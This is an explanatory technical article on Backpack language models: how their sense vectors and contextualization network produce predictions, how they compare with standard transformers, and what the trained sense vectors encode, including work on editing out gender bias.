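# Backpack sense vectors and word meaning in standard transformers

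## Word vectors, word senses and the question at issue

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, neural networks in which each word passes through a stack of layers that mix in information from the words before it. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Backpack, a variant of the transformer that has a fixed set of vectors (lists of numbers), called sense vectors, for each word in its vocabulary and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. Because the prediction comes from a sum, a researcher can see which words a sense vector makes more likely and know in advance what kind of effect changing it will have.

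A standard transformer has no such set of vectors in its design. "Standard transformer" here means the usual architecture for language models, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies as that of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models (with the caveat that OpenAI has not disclosed the designs of GPT-4 and GPT-5). Such a model might still develop something like sense vectors during training. If it does, we can learn something about the models people actually use by studying Backpacks; otherwise, sense vectors are a product of one unusual design.

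### From a token to a prediction

The word "bank" has different meanings in "They walked round the pond and sat on the bank" and "They took the cheque and drove to the bank". A tokenizer first splits each sentence into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, drawn from a fixed list. The GPT-2 list that Hewitt and colleagues use has 50,257 entries. The model then looks up each token's input embedding, a single vector learned in training. "Bank" gets the same input embedding in both sentences because the lookup depends only on the token, not on the words around it.

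The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a stream that starts with the input embedding and passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each of which adds something to it. The hidden state is the running total at a given position after a given layer. By the upper layers, the hidden state at "bank" can differ a great deal between the pond sentence and the cheque sentence.

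Each block has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from other positions. A head at the position of "bank" multiplies the hidden state there by one matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the hidden state at every position up to and including "bank" by another matrix to get a "key". The dot product of the query with a key, after some scaling, scores how relevant that position is. A softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers summing to one, converts the scores into weights. The head then adds to the hidden state at position $i$ the sum

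$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$ (after a normalization step), $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on that position, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. The product $W_O W_V$ is the head's OV map. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ change with every text, while the OV map stays the same once training is over. In the pond sentence, a head that puts a high weight on "pond" writes a transformed copy of the "pond" vector into the position of "bank", and later layers can use that to tell which kind of bank it is.

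The block's other part, the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. In the original design, it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, sets all negative results to zero, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back into the stream. Setting negatives to zero makes the layer non-linear, meaning that its output for the sum of two vectors is generally not the sum of its outputs for each. This non-linearity is a large part of why it is hard to tell how changing the embedding of "bank" would affect a transformer's predictions without rerunning the model on the text. Hewitt and colleagues designed the Backpack to avoid this difficulty.

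After the last layer, the output matrix turns the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. A word's logit is the dot product of the final hidden state with that word's column in the matrix. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio of two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "of" is 2 higher than the logit of "teller", the model gives "of" about 7.4 times the probability of "teller".

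A transformer also processes text from left to right. In "The bank was muddy", the hidden state at "bank" cannot reflect the word "muddy", because attention heads have no access to later words. This is why both example sentences put the evidence before the ambiguous word. The hidden states are the only channel through which the model's components pass information between layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed* (2026) states as a formal proposition. So any information a transformer has computed about "bank" must be in those vectors or in the weights that act on them.

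### One vector for several meanings

Researchers worried about ambiguous words well before transformers existed. The older models gave each word one vector, placed so that words with similar contexts lay close together, and nothing came after the lookup to correct it. In *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*, Reisinger and Mooney (2010) pointed out that "club" is similar to "bat" and to "association", which are nothing like each other. Distances have to obey the triangle inequality. For "bank" this means

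$$d(\text{river}, \text{loan}) \le d(\text{river}, \text{bank}) + d(\text{bank}, \text{loan})$$

so if "bank" sits near both "river" and "loan", those two cannot be far apart, although they have no business being close. Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*, made the same complaint about "plant", which pulls "pollen" towards "refinery". They conceded that a vector with many dimensions can be fairly close to several regions at once, but the inequality still holds.

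The remedy was to learn several vectors per word by clustering its contexts. "Bank", for example, might get one vector for river contexts and another for money contexts. Reisinger and Mooney collected the occurrences of a word in a corpus, described each by the words in a ten-word window around it, grouped similar occurrences, and averaged each group into a separate vector. Neelakantan and colleagues learned the groups and the vectors together. At each occurrence of a word, their program averaged the vectors of the surrounding words, picked the word's cluster closest to that average, and updated only that cluster's vector. One version created a new cluster when a context was too different from all the existing ones, so the number of vectors could vary from word to word.

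Several vectors per word matched human similarity ratings better than one. On WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people rated for similarity, Reisinger and Mooney's correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.53 with a single vector to 0.76 with twenty clusters (using Wikipedia text and their best features). Neelakantan and colleagues tested on word pairs shown in sentences. With vectors of 300 numbers, their single-vector model reached a correlation of 65.2 (on a scale where 100 is perfect). Three vectors per word reached 69.3 when the comparison used all of them and weighted each by its fit to the context. When the comparison used only the best-fitting vector for each word, the score fell to 57.3, well below the single-vector model. If each vector stood for one meaning, choosing the right one should have helped. Some of the loss may come from choosing the wrong cluster, but it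 also suggests that the vectors were not meanings in the usual sense.

### Dictionary senses and predictive components

A dictionary sense is one of the meanings a lexicographer lists for a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the financial institution and the sloping land beside water as senses of "bank". Lexicographers have tests for when to split a word into senses. One test is to combine two uses in a single phrase. "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds wrong, which is evidence that the two uses of "serve" are separate senses. The tests still leave much to judgment. In "The bank is on the corner", "bank" refers to a building, which is not quite the institution but not quite a separate meaning either. Dictionaries also tend to split senses more finely than most computational work needs.

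A model trained to predict words need not follow these divisions, because any component that helps predict nearby words improves its performance. One of Reisinger and Mooney's clusters for "position" had "intensity", "winds", "hour" and "gust" as its nearest words, apparently because so many texts report the position of a hurricane, which a dictionary would not list as a separate meaning. When they compared their clusters with human judgements of how alike two uses of the same word are, the correlation was 0.04, close to zero. Yet the same kinds of vectors had improved the similarity scores. Neelakantan and colleagues' program, which could vary the number of clusters per word, produced four for "plant": seeds and pollen, botanical families, factories, and power stations. The split between factories and power stations looks more like a difference between kinds of article than between meanings.

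The same could be true of "bank". A component that raises the logits of "account", "holiday" and "robber" would be useful because those words often come right after "bank", but it would correspond to no dictionary entry. Hewitt and colleagues say explicitly that their sense vectors do not learn classic word senses. One sense vector of "science" favours "fiction" and "denial", and another favours "settled". The name "sense vector" is therefore a little misleading. In a standard transformer, one should look for a set of fixed components for each token, each specialized for some of the contexts in which the token occurs. Evidence that a transformer can distinguish a riverbank from a savings bank is weaker, because a model could do this without any fixed components.

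### Three claims about standard transformers

The question whether standard transformers contain something like sense vectors runs together at least three claims, which concern different parts of the model.

The embedding claim is that sense-like vectors are additive parts of the input embedding. For example, the vector for "bank" would be roughly $a\,v_{\text{money}} + b\,v_{\text{river}}$, for some positive numbers $a$ and $b$. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) made this claim, called linear superposition, about older word vectors in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. As they note, any vector can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, so the claim has very little content unless something other than the sum determines the parts.

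The weights claim is that the trained weights contain fixed maps from a token to sense-like vectors. The obvious candidates are the OV maps. Multiplying the input embedding of "bank" by the OV map of a first-layer head gives the same vector in every text, leaving aside position information and normalization, so twelve heads give twelve such vectors. Hewitt and colleagues show that a single attention layer is a Backpack with these products as its sense vectors. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that the hidden state of a model with attention heads but no feed-forward layers is a linear combination of the embeddings and the heads' outputs, even when the model has several layers. The existence of some fixed vectors therefore follows from the algebra alone. It is an empirical question whether they are sense-like and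 how much they contribute to the predictions of a deep model, where feed-forward layers intervene and most heads read hidden states that already depend on context.

The hidden-state claim is that hidden states carry information about the sense of a word in its context. For example, one can tell from the vector at "bank" in the pond sentence that the word does not refer to a financial institution.

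Any of these claims can be true while another is false. The input embedding of "bank" might be little more than an arbitrary label, with a feed-forward layer that detects "bank" near "pond" and adds a riverbank vector that the embedding lacked. The hidden-state claim would then be true and the embedding claim false. Or the embedding might be simply the sum of a money part and a river part that no single head separates. The embedding claim would then be true, but the OV maps would not support the weights claim. The hidden-state claim is the easiest to believe beforehand, since a model that predicts well after both sentences has to treat the two uses of "bank" differently. For the same reason, it is the least relevant to sense vectors, which are fixed.

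### Present, readable and used

The evidence for any of these claims can also vary considerably in strength. Information is present in a vector if some function, however complicated, can recover it. This is a weak requirement, because the raw text of the pond sentence also contains the information that the bank is a riverbank, yet nobody would say that the text represents the sense.

Linear readability is a stronger condition. It requires that a weighted sum of the vector's entries, compared with a threshold, separate river uses from money uses. Researchers test this with a probe, a classifier trained on a model's representations without further training of the model (Iyyer, 2024, course slides *Probing / interpretability*). A linear probe is a fairly strict test because it is too simple to do much of the disambiguation itself. Linear readability also matters because attention heads and the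 output layer begin by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, so information in this form is directly available to them.

But a probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't use. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and observe the output. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the pond sentence, saves the hidden state at "bank", and substitutes it for the corresponding hidden state while the model processes the cheque sentence. If the logits then shift towards continuations that suit a riverbank, something in the saved vector affected the output. That could be something other than the word's sense, because the vector also carries traces of "walked" and "sat", so a careful experiment changes as little as possible. Minneker (2026), in the lecture *Interpretability*, makes the same distinction between representational evidence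 from probes and causal evidence from patching.

### Created or exposed

If a trained Backpack has clearly specialized sense vectors, the architecture may have created them. The transformer inside a Backpack can affect the output only by setting the weights on fixed vectors, so whatever the model learns about what "bank" predicts has to be stored in the few vectors assigned to "bank", and training should push those vectors to differ. Alternatively, language models in general might learn components of this kind, and the Backpack architecture just makes them easy to find.

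Creation would be more likely if the divisions between a word's sense vectors changed a lot when designers altered the constraints but kept the training text the same, or if a search of ordinary transformers found nothing more sense-like than the same search of a randomly initialized model. The best evidence for exposure would be similar divisions of the same words in a transformer trained without the constraint, together with interventions showing that the model uses them. The search method matters a great deal. Some researchers train an extra module on top of an already trained standard transformer to obtain sense-like vectors, called induced senses. A module that has to produce sixteen vectors per word will do so whether or not the transformer had anything of the kind, so success would show only that the transformer contained the information needed to build them.

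Both explanations could also be partly right. Texts about rivers and texts about money use "bank" differently, and any good language model has to learn that, but the division into a fixed number of vectors could still come from the Backpack's design. Hewitt and colleagues similarly suggest that the architecture may explain why a given sense number tends to play a related role for many different words in their models, since the Backpack computes its sense vectors with one feed-forward network whose weights all words share.

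## How a Backpack turns sense vectors into predictions

A Backpack has a sense network, which computes a token's sense vectors from that token alone, and a contextualization network, which is a transformer that processes the whole text so far and outputs only the weights for summing the sense vectors. The main model of Hewitt and colleagues has 16 sense vectors per token, so after the two-word prefix "river bank" the sum has 32 terms.

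### Sixteen vectors from one embedding

The input embedding of a token $x$ is a column of the matrix $E$, written $Ex$. The sense network, $\mathrm{FF}$, maps this one vector to $k$ vectors of the same length:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{FF}(Ex) = \big(C(x)_1, \dots, C(x)_k\big)$$

In the main model, an embedding consists of 768 numbers. The sense network normalizes them, then passes them through a hidden layer of 3,072 units and back down to 768. A second hidden layer of 3,072 units leads to an output of 12,288 numbers, which the network splits into 16 vectors of 768 numbers each. Each hidden layer applies a non-linear function. An implementation of the model, Stanford NLP's *Source code for pyvene.models.backpack_gpt2.modelings_backpack_gpt2*, shows that the sense network receives only the embedding, with no information about the token's position or the neighbouring words. After training, one can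 therefore compute the sense vectors once for the whole vocabulary and then look them up.

Hewitt and colleagues used a shared network to produce the sense vectors because learning each vector separately would have required a very large table. With 50,257 tokens and 16 vectors each, the table would hold about 618 million numbers, several times as many as the rest of the model. The shared network accounts for nearly all of the 46 million parameters that the Backpack adds to its transformer.

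Because "bank" and "shore" go through the same network, any difference between their sense vectors must come from their input embeddings. The single embedding of "bank" therefore determines all 16 of its sense vectors. This does not support the embedding claim that a word's vector is a weighted sum of vectors for its meanings. The sense network is non-linear, so the embedding does not have to contain the sense vectors as additive parts, and their content could be stored in the network's weights instead.

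The matrix $E$ also supplies the inputs of the contextualization network and serves as the output matrix. Changing the embedding of "bank" would therefore change the sense vectors of "bank", the weights in any text that contains "bank", and the logit of "bank" as a next word in every context. Changing a sense vector after the sense network has computed it affects only the sum.

### Weights from a transformer

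The contextualization network starts out as an ordinary transformer, with 12 layers in the main model. It turns the embedded text into hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$. A standard transformer would now multiply the last hidden state by the output matrix. A Backpack uses the hidden states only to compare positions with each other. For each sense number $\ell$ it has a query matrix $Q_\ell$ and a key matrix $K_\ell$, which reduce a hidden state to 48 numbers (768 divided by 16), and it computes

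$$s_{\ell ij} = \frac{(Q_\ell h_i)\cdot(K_\ell h_j)}{\sqrt{48}}, \qquad \alpha_{\ell ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{\ell ij})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(s_{\ell im})}$$

Here $i$ is the position from which the model predicts the next word, and $j$ is the position that supplies the sense vector. This is the part of an attention head that produces attention weights, with one head for each sense number. The sense vectors take the place of the value and output matrices.

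The softmax runs over positions, separately for each sense number. The weights are therefore all positive (some may be close to zero), and for each sense number they sum to one over the words of the text. A higher weight on sense 2 of "river" leaves less for sense 2 of "bank", but senses 1 and 2 of "bank" can both have a high weight at once.

The model then adds up the weighted sense vectors and multiplies the result by the output matrix:

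$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(E^\top o_i)$$

The indices follow Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, where the vector at one position predicts the token at the next. (The original formula gives both the same index, which is confusing.)

No further step comes between the sum and the output matrix, as Stanford NLP's code also shows. This is a real difference from GPT-2, which normalizes its final hidden state first. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its own spread, so the effect of each term would depend on all the others. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, point out that any normalization at this point would make the output non-linear in the sense vectors. Without it, the logit of a word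 $w$ is simply

$$\sum_{j \le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\,\big(e_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big)$$

where $e_w$ is the column of $E$ for $w$. The dot product in brackets is the same in every text. Context can only multiply it by a number between zero and one. When Skianis and colleagues checked this on the released Backpack, the separate contributions added up to the model's actual logits with a relative error of $4 \times 10^{-7}$, which is about what one would expect from rounding. None of the weights was negative.

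### "River bank", worked through

The table shows an example with invented numbers, in which a small Backpack has two sense vectors per word, the prefix is "river bank", and the only possible next words are "water" and "money". The score columns contain the fixed dot products, and the last two columns contain those scores multiplied by the weights.

| Sense vector | Score for "water" | Score for "money" | Weight | Added to "water" | Added to "money" |
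|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| bank 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| river 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| bank 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Logit | | | | 4.7 | 0.4 |

For each of senses 1 and 2, the weights over the two words sum to one. The softmax gives "water" a probability of $e^{4.7}/(e^{4.7}+e^{0.4})$, or about 0.99.

Setting bank 2 to zero lowers the logit of "water" by exactly 3.2, to 1.5, and leaves that of "money" at 0.4, so the probability of "water" becomes 0.75. These values can be calculated without rerunning the model, because the edit cannot change the weights. The contextualization network computes the weights from the input embeddings and never receives the sense vectors.

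The exactness applies to logits, and so to the ratio of two probabilities. Removing bank 2 divides the odds of "water" against "money" by $e^{3.2}$, or about 25. In another text that gave bank 2 the same weight, the odds would change by the same factor, but the probabilities could change by different amounts. For example, if "water" had started at 0.20, it would have fallen to about 0.01. The weight usually differs between texts, so one knows in advance only the direction of the effect and its relative size for different words.

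The example also shows that a word can affect the prediction both through its own sense vectors and by changing the weights on other words' senses. If the text consisted only of "bank", each sense would have just one position to put its weight on, so both weights would be 1. The logits for "water" and "money" would then both be 4, making the two words equally likely. Putting "river" in front makes the logit for "water" 4.3 higher than the logit for "money". The sense vectors of "river" account for 1.5 of this difference. The other 2.8 comes from the new weights on "bank". The weight on bank 1 drops from 1 to 0.1, which lowers the logit for "money" by 3.6, and the weight on bank 2 drops from 1 to 0.8, which lowers the logit for "water" by 0.8. Most of the effect of "river" is therefore missing from its own rows in the table. The table shows how much each sense vector adds to the logits, but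 not how much the prediction would change if a word were removed.

### What positive weights can express

The contextualization network alone could not have produced the effect of deleting bank 2. If it took all the weight off bank 2, that weight would have to go to river 2, which would add its full 3 to the logit of "water". Sense 2 therefore adds between 3 and 4 to "water" whatever the weights, while sense 1 can add at most 4 to "money". With these sense vectors, no weights could raise the probability of "money" after "river bank" above 0.73.

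The network can move a sense's weight from one word to another but cannot switch the sense off. How much this matters depends on the other words in the text. If the prefix were "the river bank" and the second sense vector of "the" favoured neither "water" nor "money", putting sense 2's weight on "the" would be almost as good as switching sense 2 off. Longer texts offer more words that can take the weight in this way.

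Skianis and colleagues describe the limit geometrically. For each sense number, the weighted average must lie in the convex hull of that sense's vectors in the text, the smallest region that contains all of them and every straight line between two of its points. For two words this is just the line segment between two vectors. The output is the sum of one such point for each sense number. A context can therefore select a sense of a word or ignore it, but cannot count it as evidence against a continuation that the sense vector favours. (Skianis and colleagues went on to build a version with negative weights.)

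Hewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether Backpacks are less expressive than standard transformers. They observe that if a text supplies at least as many linearly independent sense vectors as each vector has entries, a sufficiently complex contextualization network could treat them as an arbitrary basis, a set of vectors that can be combined to produce any other. The main model has 16 sense vectors per token and 768 entries per vector, so this would take at least 48 different tokens. But a basis can produce every vector only if the weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones. The model's weights are positive and sum to one for each sense number, which leaves a large part of the space out of reach, so the argument does not settle the question.

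They also reply to the worry that adding vectors cannot handle negation. A network that recognizes the negation can adjust the weights, as long as the text contains words whose sense vectors favour the right predictions. After "The film was not good", for example, the model could put less weight on the senses of "good" that favour praise, but another word in the sentence would need sense vectors that favour criticism. This seems right, but it is an argument that Backpacks could handle such cases, and only their measured performance can show how well they do.

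### Bag-of-words as the simplest Backpack

Word2vec, a family of methods for learning word vectors that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, includes a model called continuous bag-of-words. It predicts a missing word from the words around it, on both sides. The model averages the vectors $v_x$ of the $n$ surrounding words and multiplies the average by an output matrix $U$:

$$\bar v = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, v_{x_j}, \qquad p(x_{\text{missing}} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = \mathrm{softmax}(U\bar v)$$

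Hewitt and colleagues show that this is a Backpack with one sense vector per word, $C(x) = v_x$, and every weight equal to $1/n$. The general definition of a Backpack doesn't require the model to work from left to right or to use the same matrix for input and output, so it covers this model despite those two differences.

In the "river bank" example, suppose each word had only one vector, the sum of its two sense vectors. "River" would then have scores of 4 for "water" and 0 for "money", and "bank" would have 4 for each. Averaging these gives 4 for "water" and 2 for "money", so "water" would have a probability of 0.88. The model would make the same prediction after "bank river", and "bank" would raise the scores of "water" and "money" equally in every text. A Backpack instead has several vectors per word, and its weights depend on which words occur and in what order. Hewitt and colleagues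 chose the name because a backpack is like a bag but more orderly.

The connection to word2vec gives some reason to expect structure in sense vectors. Word2vec's vectors have well-known regularities, even though they were trained only to predict words. A Backpack also learns its sense vectors by predicting words, and each one adds to the scores of the words it helps to predict. But bag-of-words vectors acquire their structure without a network to set the weights, so the same regularities may not appear in sense vectors.

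### Training and performance

Hewitt and colleagues trained their Backpacks like any other language model, by adjusting all the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The training data contained no dictionary entries or sense labels, and the objective did not reward the sense vectors for being different from each other or easy to interpret. The text came from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Each model trained for 100,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or about 52 billion tokens in total, roughly five passes over the data. According to Stanford NLP's *Model Card for Backpack-GPT2*, training the main model took about four days on four A100 graphics processors.

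Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks in three sizes. For each size, they also trained a standard transformer of the same design as the Backpack's contextualization network, on the same data for the same number of steps. They tested the models on held-out OpenWebText, on Wikipedia articles, and on two more specialized tests, LAMBADA and BLiMP. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which is meant to require information from much earlier in the passage. BLiMP consists of pairs of minimally different sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

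| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, OpenWebText | Perplexity, Wikipedia | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | BLiMP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro Backpack | 40M | 31.5 | 71.5 | 24.7 | 75.6 |
| Micro transformer | 30M | 34.4 | 79.5 | 21.3 | 77.8 |
| Mini Backpack | 100M | 23.5 | 49.0 | 31.6 | 76.2 |
| Mini transformer | 70M | 24.5 | 52.8 | 29.7 | 80.4 |
| Small Backpack | 170M | 20.1 | 40.9 | 37.5 | 76.3 |
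| Small transformer | 124M | 20.2 | 42.2 | 34.9 | 81.9 |

At the largest size, the Backpack and the standard transformer predict OpenWebText equally well. On LAMBADA, the Backpack has lower perplexity (26.5 against 32.7) and higher accuracy. A language model can therefore still predict well when every prediction has to go through a weighted sum of fixed vectors, which was not obvious beforehand. Skianis and colleagues later measured the released Backpack's perplexity on OpenWebText as 19.6, close to the published figure.

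The comparison favours the Backpack, though, because the Backpack is a transformer with a sense network added, which gives it 46 million more parameters. The comparison doesn't test what the same parameters would have achieved as extra transformer layers, and when Skianis and colleagues compared models of equal size, the transformer did better. The Backpack's advantage on OpenWebText also shrinks as the models grow, from 2.9 points of perplexity to 1.0 to 0.1. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate from, and Hewitt and colleagues trained only one model of the largest size. They say they don't know whether Backpacks would remain competitive at larger scales.

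The Backpacks do worse on BLiMP. As the models grow, the transformers improve from 77.8 to 81.9 while the Backpacks hardly improve, so the gap widens from about 2 points to more than 5. Hewitt and colleagues find this curious but don't explain it. One guess is that grammatical judgements often depend on distinctions such as "laugh" against "laughs", which a Backpack can express only by shifting weight between the sense vectors of the words in the sentence. The result at least suggests that a Backpack and a transformer with equal perplexity can have learned different things.

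Backpacks are also slower than the underlying transformer alone, taking about 1.4 times as long to process a batch of text on an A100 at all three sizes. They take longer to converge in training too. After training, storing the finished sense vectors and loading only those for the words in the text saves some of the extra time.

### How many sense vectors a word needs

To see whether several sense vectors per word are necessary, Hewitt and colleagues trained Mini-sized Backpacks with different values of $k$ for 50,000 steps, half the usual number. These models had a slightly smaller sense network than the main ones. The perplexities are those in the text of the paper. (A table in the appendix gives 38.5 for the first and 24.0 for the last.)

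| Sense vectors per word | Total parameters | Perplexity, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3M | 38.6 |
| 4 | 75.6M | 29.3 |
| 16 | 80.5M | 26.0 |
| 64 | 100.2M | 24.1 |

The contextualization network has 72.7 million parameters in all four models. Going from one sense vector to four adds only 1.3 million parameters and lowers perplexity by more than 9 points, so the number of vectors must matter apart from the parameters it adds. Going from 16 to 64 is harder to interpret because it lowers perplexity by about 2 points while adding almost 20 million parameters, which might also have helped if used in another way.

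With $k = 1$, the output has to be a weighted average of one vector per word, so a word can have more influence only if the others have less. Extra sense vectors relax this limit for every word, including words with a single dictionary sense. The steady improvement up to 64 vectors per word fits this explanation better than the idea that words need several vectors because they have several meanings, since few words have anything like 64 meanings.

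Hewitt and colleagues conclude more modestly from the experiment that a word's sense vectors should at least become linearly independent. If one sense vector were a combination of the others, they argue, the model would in effect have fewer of them, and its perplexity would be higher. This is not quite a proof, because linearly dependent vectors can still be useful. If the second sense vector of every word were the opposite of the first, the model could use the pair to add or subtract the same quantity, which it cannot do with one vector and a positive weight. Skianis and colleagues note that a Backpack with several senses can imitate negative weights in this way. The experiment shows that a Backpack uses its additional vectors, but it doesn't show what they contain.

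### Why a sense received its weight

The logits can be decomposed exactly only after the contextualization network has set the weights. In the "river bank" example, bank 2 contributed 3.2 to the logit of "water" because its weight was 0.8. Explaining why the weight was 0.8 would require studying the network itself, a 12-layer transformer with the usual non-linear layers and, in the main model, 124 million parameters.

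Chen and Kim encountered this problem in *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a Stanford course report that Hewitt supervised. They looked at sentences such as "The authors laugh and smile", where the plural subject "authors" requires "smile" rather than "smiles". They computed how much each sense vector in the prefix contributed to the logit of one verb form compared with the other. The largest difference came from "the", which is the same in the singular and plural versions of the sentence. Sense 5 of "the" strongly lowers the logits of plural verb forms such as "were", "have" and "remain", so the model can favour a plural verb by giving this vector less weight.

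They then ran the model on singular sentences with the weights from the matching plural sentences. In this construction, the model switched to the plural verb in all 20 cases, although the subject and its sense vectors were still singular. The reverse swap produced 13 switches out of 20. The effect was much weaker in simpler sentences, such as "The author laughs", with 7 switches out of 20 towards the plural and 1 towards the singular. Chen and Kim acknowledge that the model's general leaning towards plural verbs could explain part of the asymmetry. The weights evidently carry much grammatical information in some constructions, so someone who looked only at the contributions would credit "the" with a distinction that depends on "authors". Chen and Kim say that tracing the responsibility back to its source would require a deeper analysis of the transformer that sets the weights.

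If a Backpack treats an ambiguous word like "bank" differently after "pond" and after "cheque", its contextualization network must likewise distinguish the two uses before any sense vector enters the calculation. So the hidden-state claim can also be true of the transformer inside a Backpack. The sense vectors then determine what the model can do with the distinction.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and believe no architecture is. The exact decomposition is more useful the better the sense vectors have specialized. A powerful enough contextualization network could use the sense vectors as an arbitrary basis and predict well even if the individual vectors had no particular meaning. Each contribution to each logit would still be exactly measurable, but knowing that bank 2 had contributed 3.2 would not explain anything about the meaning of "bank".

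## What trained sense vectors encode

Hewitt and colleagues inspected their trained 170-million-parameter Backpack and found that many of its individual sense vectors have recognizable content, although that content is rarely a dictionary meaning.

### Reading a sense vector

To read sense vector $\ell$ of a word $x$, one multiplies it by the output matrix:

$$E^\top C(x)_\ell$$

The result is a list of 50,257 scores, one for each vocabulary item. These are the same fixed dot products as in the "river bank" example, where bank 2 scored 4 for "water". Hewitt and colleagues sort the list and report the words at the top. For sense 3 of "science", the top five are "fiction", "fictional", "Fiction", "literacy" and "denial".

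A list of a vector's top five words leaves out 50,252 scores, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that it gives only a small view of what the vector can do. The lowest scores can matter as much as the highest. For sense 10 of "developer", the strongest scores they report are all negative: −15.3 for "She", −15.1 for "herself" and −13.0 for "her". The vector encodes the stereotype of the male developer by making female pronouns less likely, which the top five words might not reveal. Similarly, Chen and Kim found a vector of "the" that lowers the scores of plural verbs.

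The middle of a sense vector's ranked list of scores can matter too. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt gave a Backpack the first three characters of a four-character idiom that roughly means "drawing legs on a snake", or doing something superfluous. The model correctly predicted the last character, "leg". But none of the sense vectors had an unusually high or low score for "leg", and no single vector was enough to produce the prediction.

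A word can have the highest total score without being the top word of any single sense vector. Suppose ten sense vectors have equal weight and each gives "leg" a score of 2. Each also gives a score of 5 to a different word, which the other nine vectors leave at 0. "Leg" then totals 20, and no other word totals more than 5. So the projection describes a single vector exactly, but the top words of each vector may not explain what the model predicts from their sum.

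### One index, many words

Hewitt and colleagues' word lists show how a sense number, or index, keeps a related role across many different words.

| Index | Role | Some high-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Relatedness | "tasty": delicious, culinary; "quickly": quick, fast; "believe": belief |
| 3 | Next word piece | "pizza": cutter, maker; "interest": rate, groups; "the": slightest, same |
| 14 | Objects of verbs, modifiers of nouns | "build": bridges, wall, rapport; "appreciate": nuance, beauty |
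| 7 | Associations of proper nouns | "Apple": macOS, Siri; "Obama": Barack, Michelle; "Messi": Argentina, Barcelona |
| 10 | Gendered pronouns after professions | "nurse": She |

The five example senses for "science" fit this pattern fairly well. Sense 3 has words that come right after "science", as in "science fiction" and "science denial". Sense 7 has "replication", "citation" and "Hubble", which are associations like those it has for names. Sense 8 has "experiments", "clones" and "rats". Sense 9 has "religion", but also the fragments "rology" and "nec", which are hard to explain. The top five for sense 10 are all forms or pieces of "settle", presumably because people write that the science is settled.

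The five vectors for "science" differ in the kind of word each one predicts. None of them corresponds to either of two senses a dictionary might distinguish, science as an activity and a science as a branch of knowledge. The word also has much the same meaning in "science fiction" as in "the science is settled".

An index therefore behaves like a relation that the model applies to many words. Index 3 is roughly "is often followed by", which gives "cutter" for "pizza" and "rate" for "interest". A dictionary sense, by contrast, belongs to a particular word, so the riverbank sense of "bank" has no counterpart for "pizza". If index 3 is a relation, sense 3 of "bank" should favour words that tend to follow "bank", whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution.

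One example gives a little evidence of such mixing. Skianis and colleagues trained a Backpack of the original kind, with about 70 million parameters, and looked at its two sense vectors most specific to "rock". Both mixed geology with music. The top words for one included "punk", "metal" and "shale", and those for the other included "bedrock", "punk" and "Stones". A version with negative weights separated the two meanings better. They chose this one word as an illustration, but the mixing is expected if each index applies a relation to the word as a whole.

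The relation account has limits. Index 10 gives "She" for "nurse" and "settled" for "science", and it is hard to see what single relation would produce both. Hewitt and colleagues made up the labels after looking at the word lists. They say that sense 12 captures relatedness for almost all words, but they give no count, and they describe only some of the 16 indices. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024), a later paper on changing a model's behaviour from single examples, notes that the original editing experiments used a few hand-picked sense vectors.

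A topic such as gender doesn't have to stay in one index either. Hewitt and colleagues reduced gender bias by turning down sense 10. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, adapted the released model to rank documents and searched for gendered indices more systematically. For each index, they measured the similarity between the sense vectors of opposed words such as "he" and "she" and averaged it over many pairs. They took the lowest averages as a sign that an index separates the genders, and turned down the two indices that scored lowest. They chose to use two, so this doesn't show that exactly two indices carry gender, but they evidently did not consider one enough.

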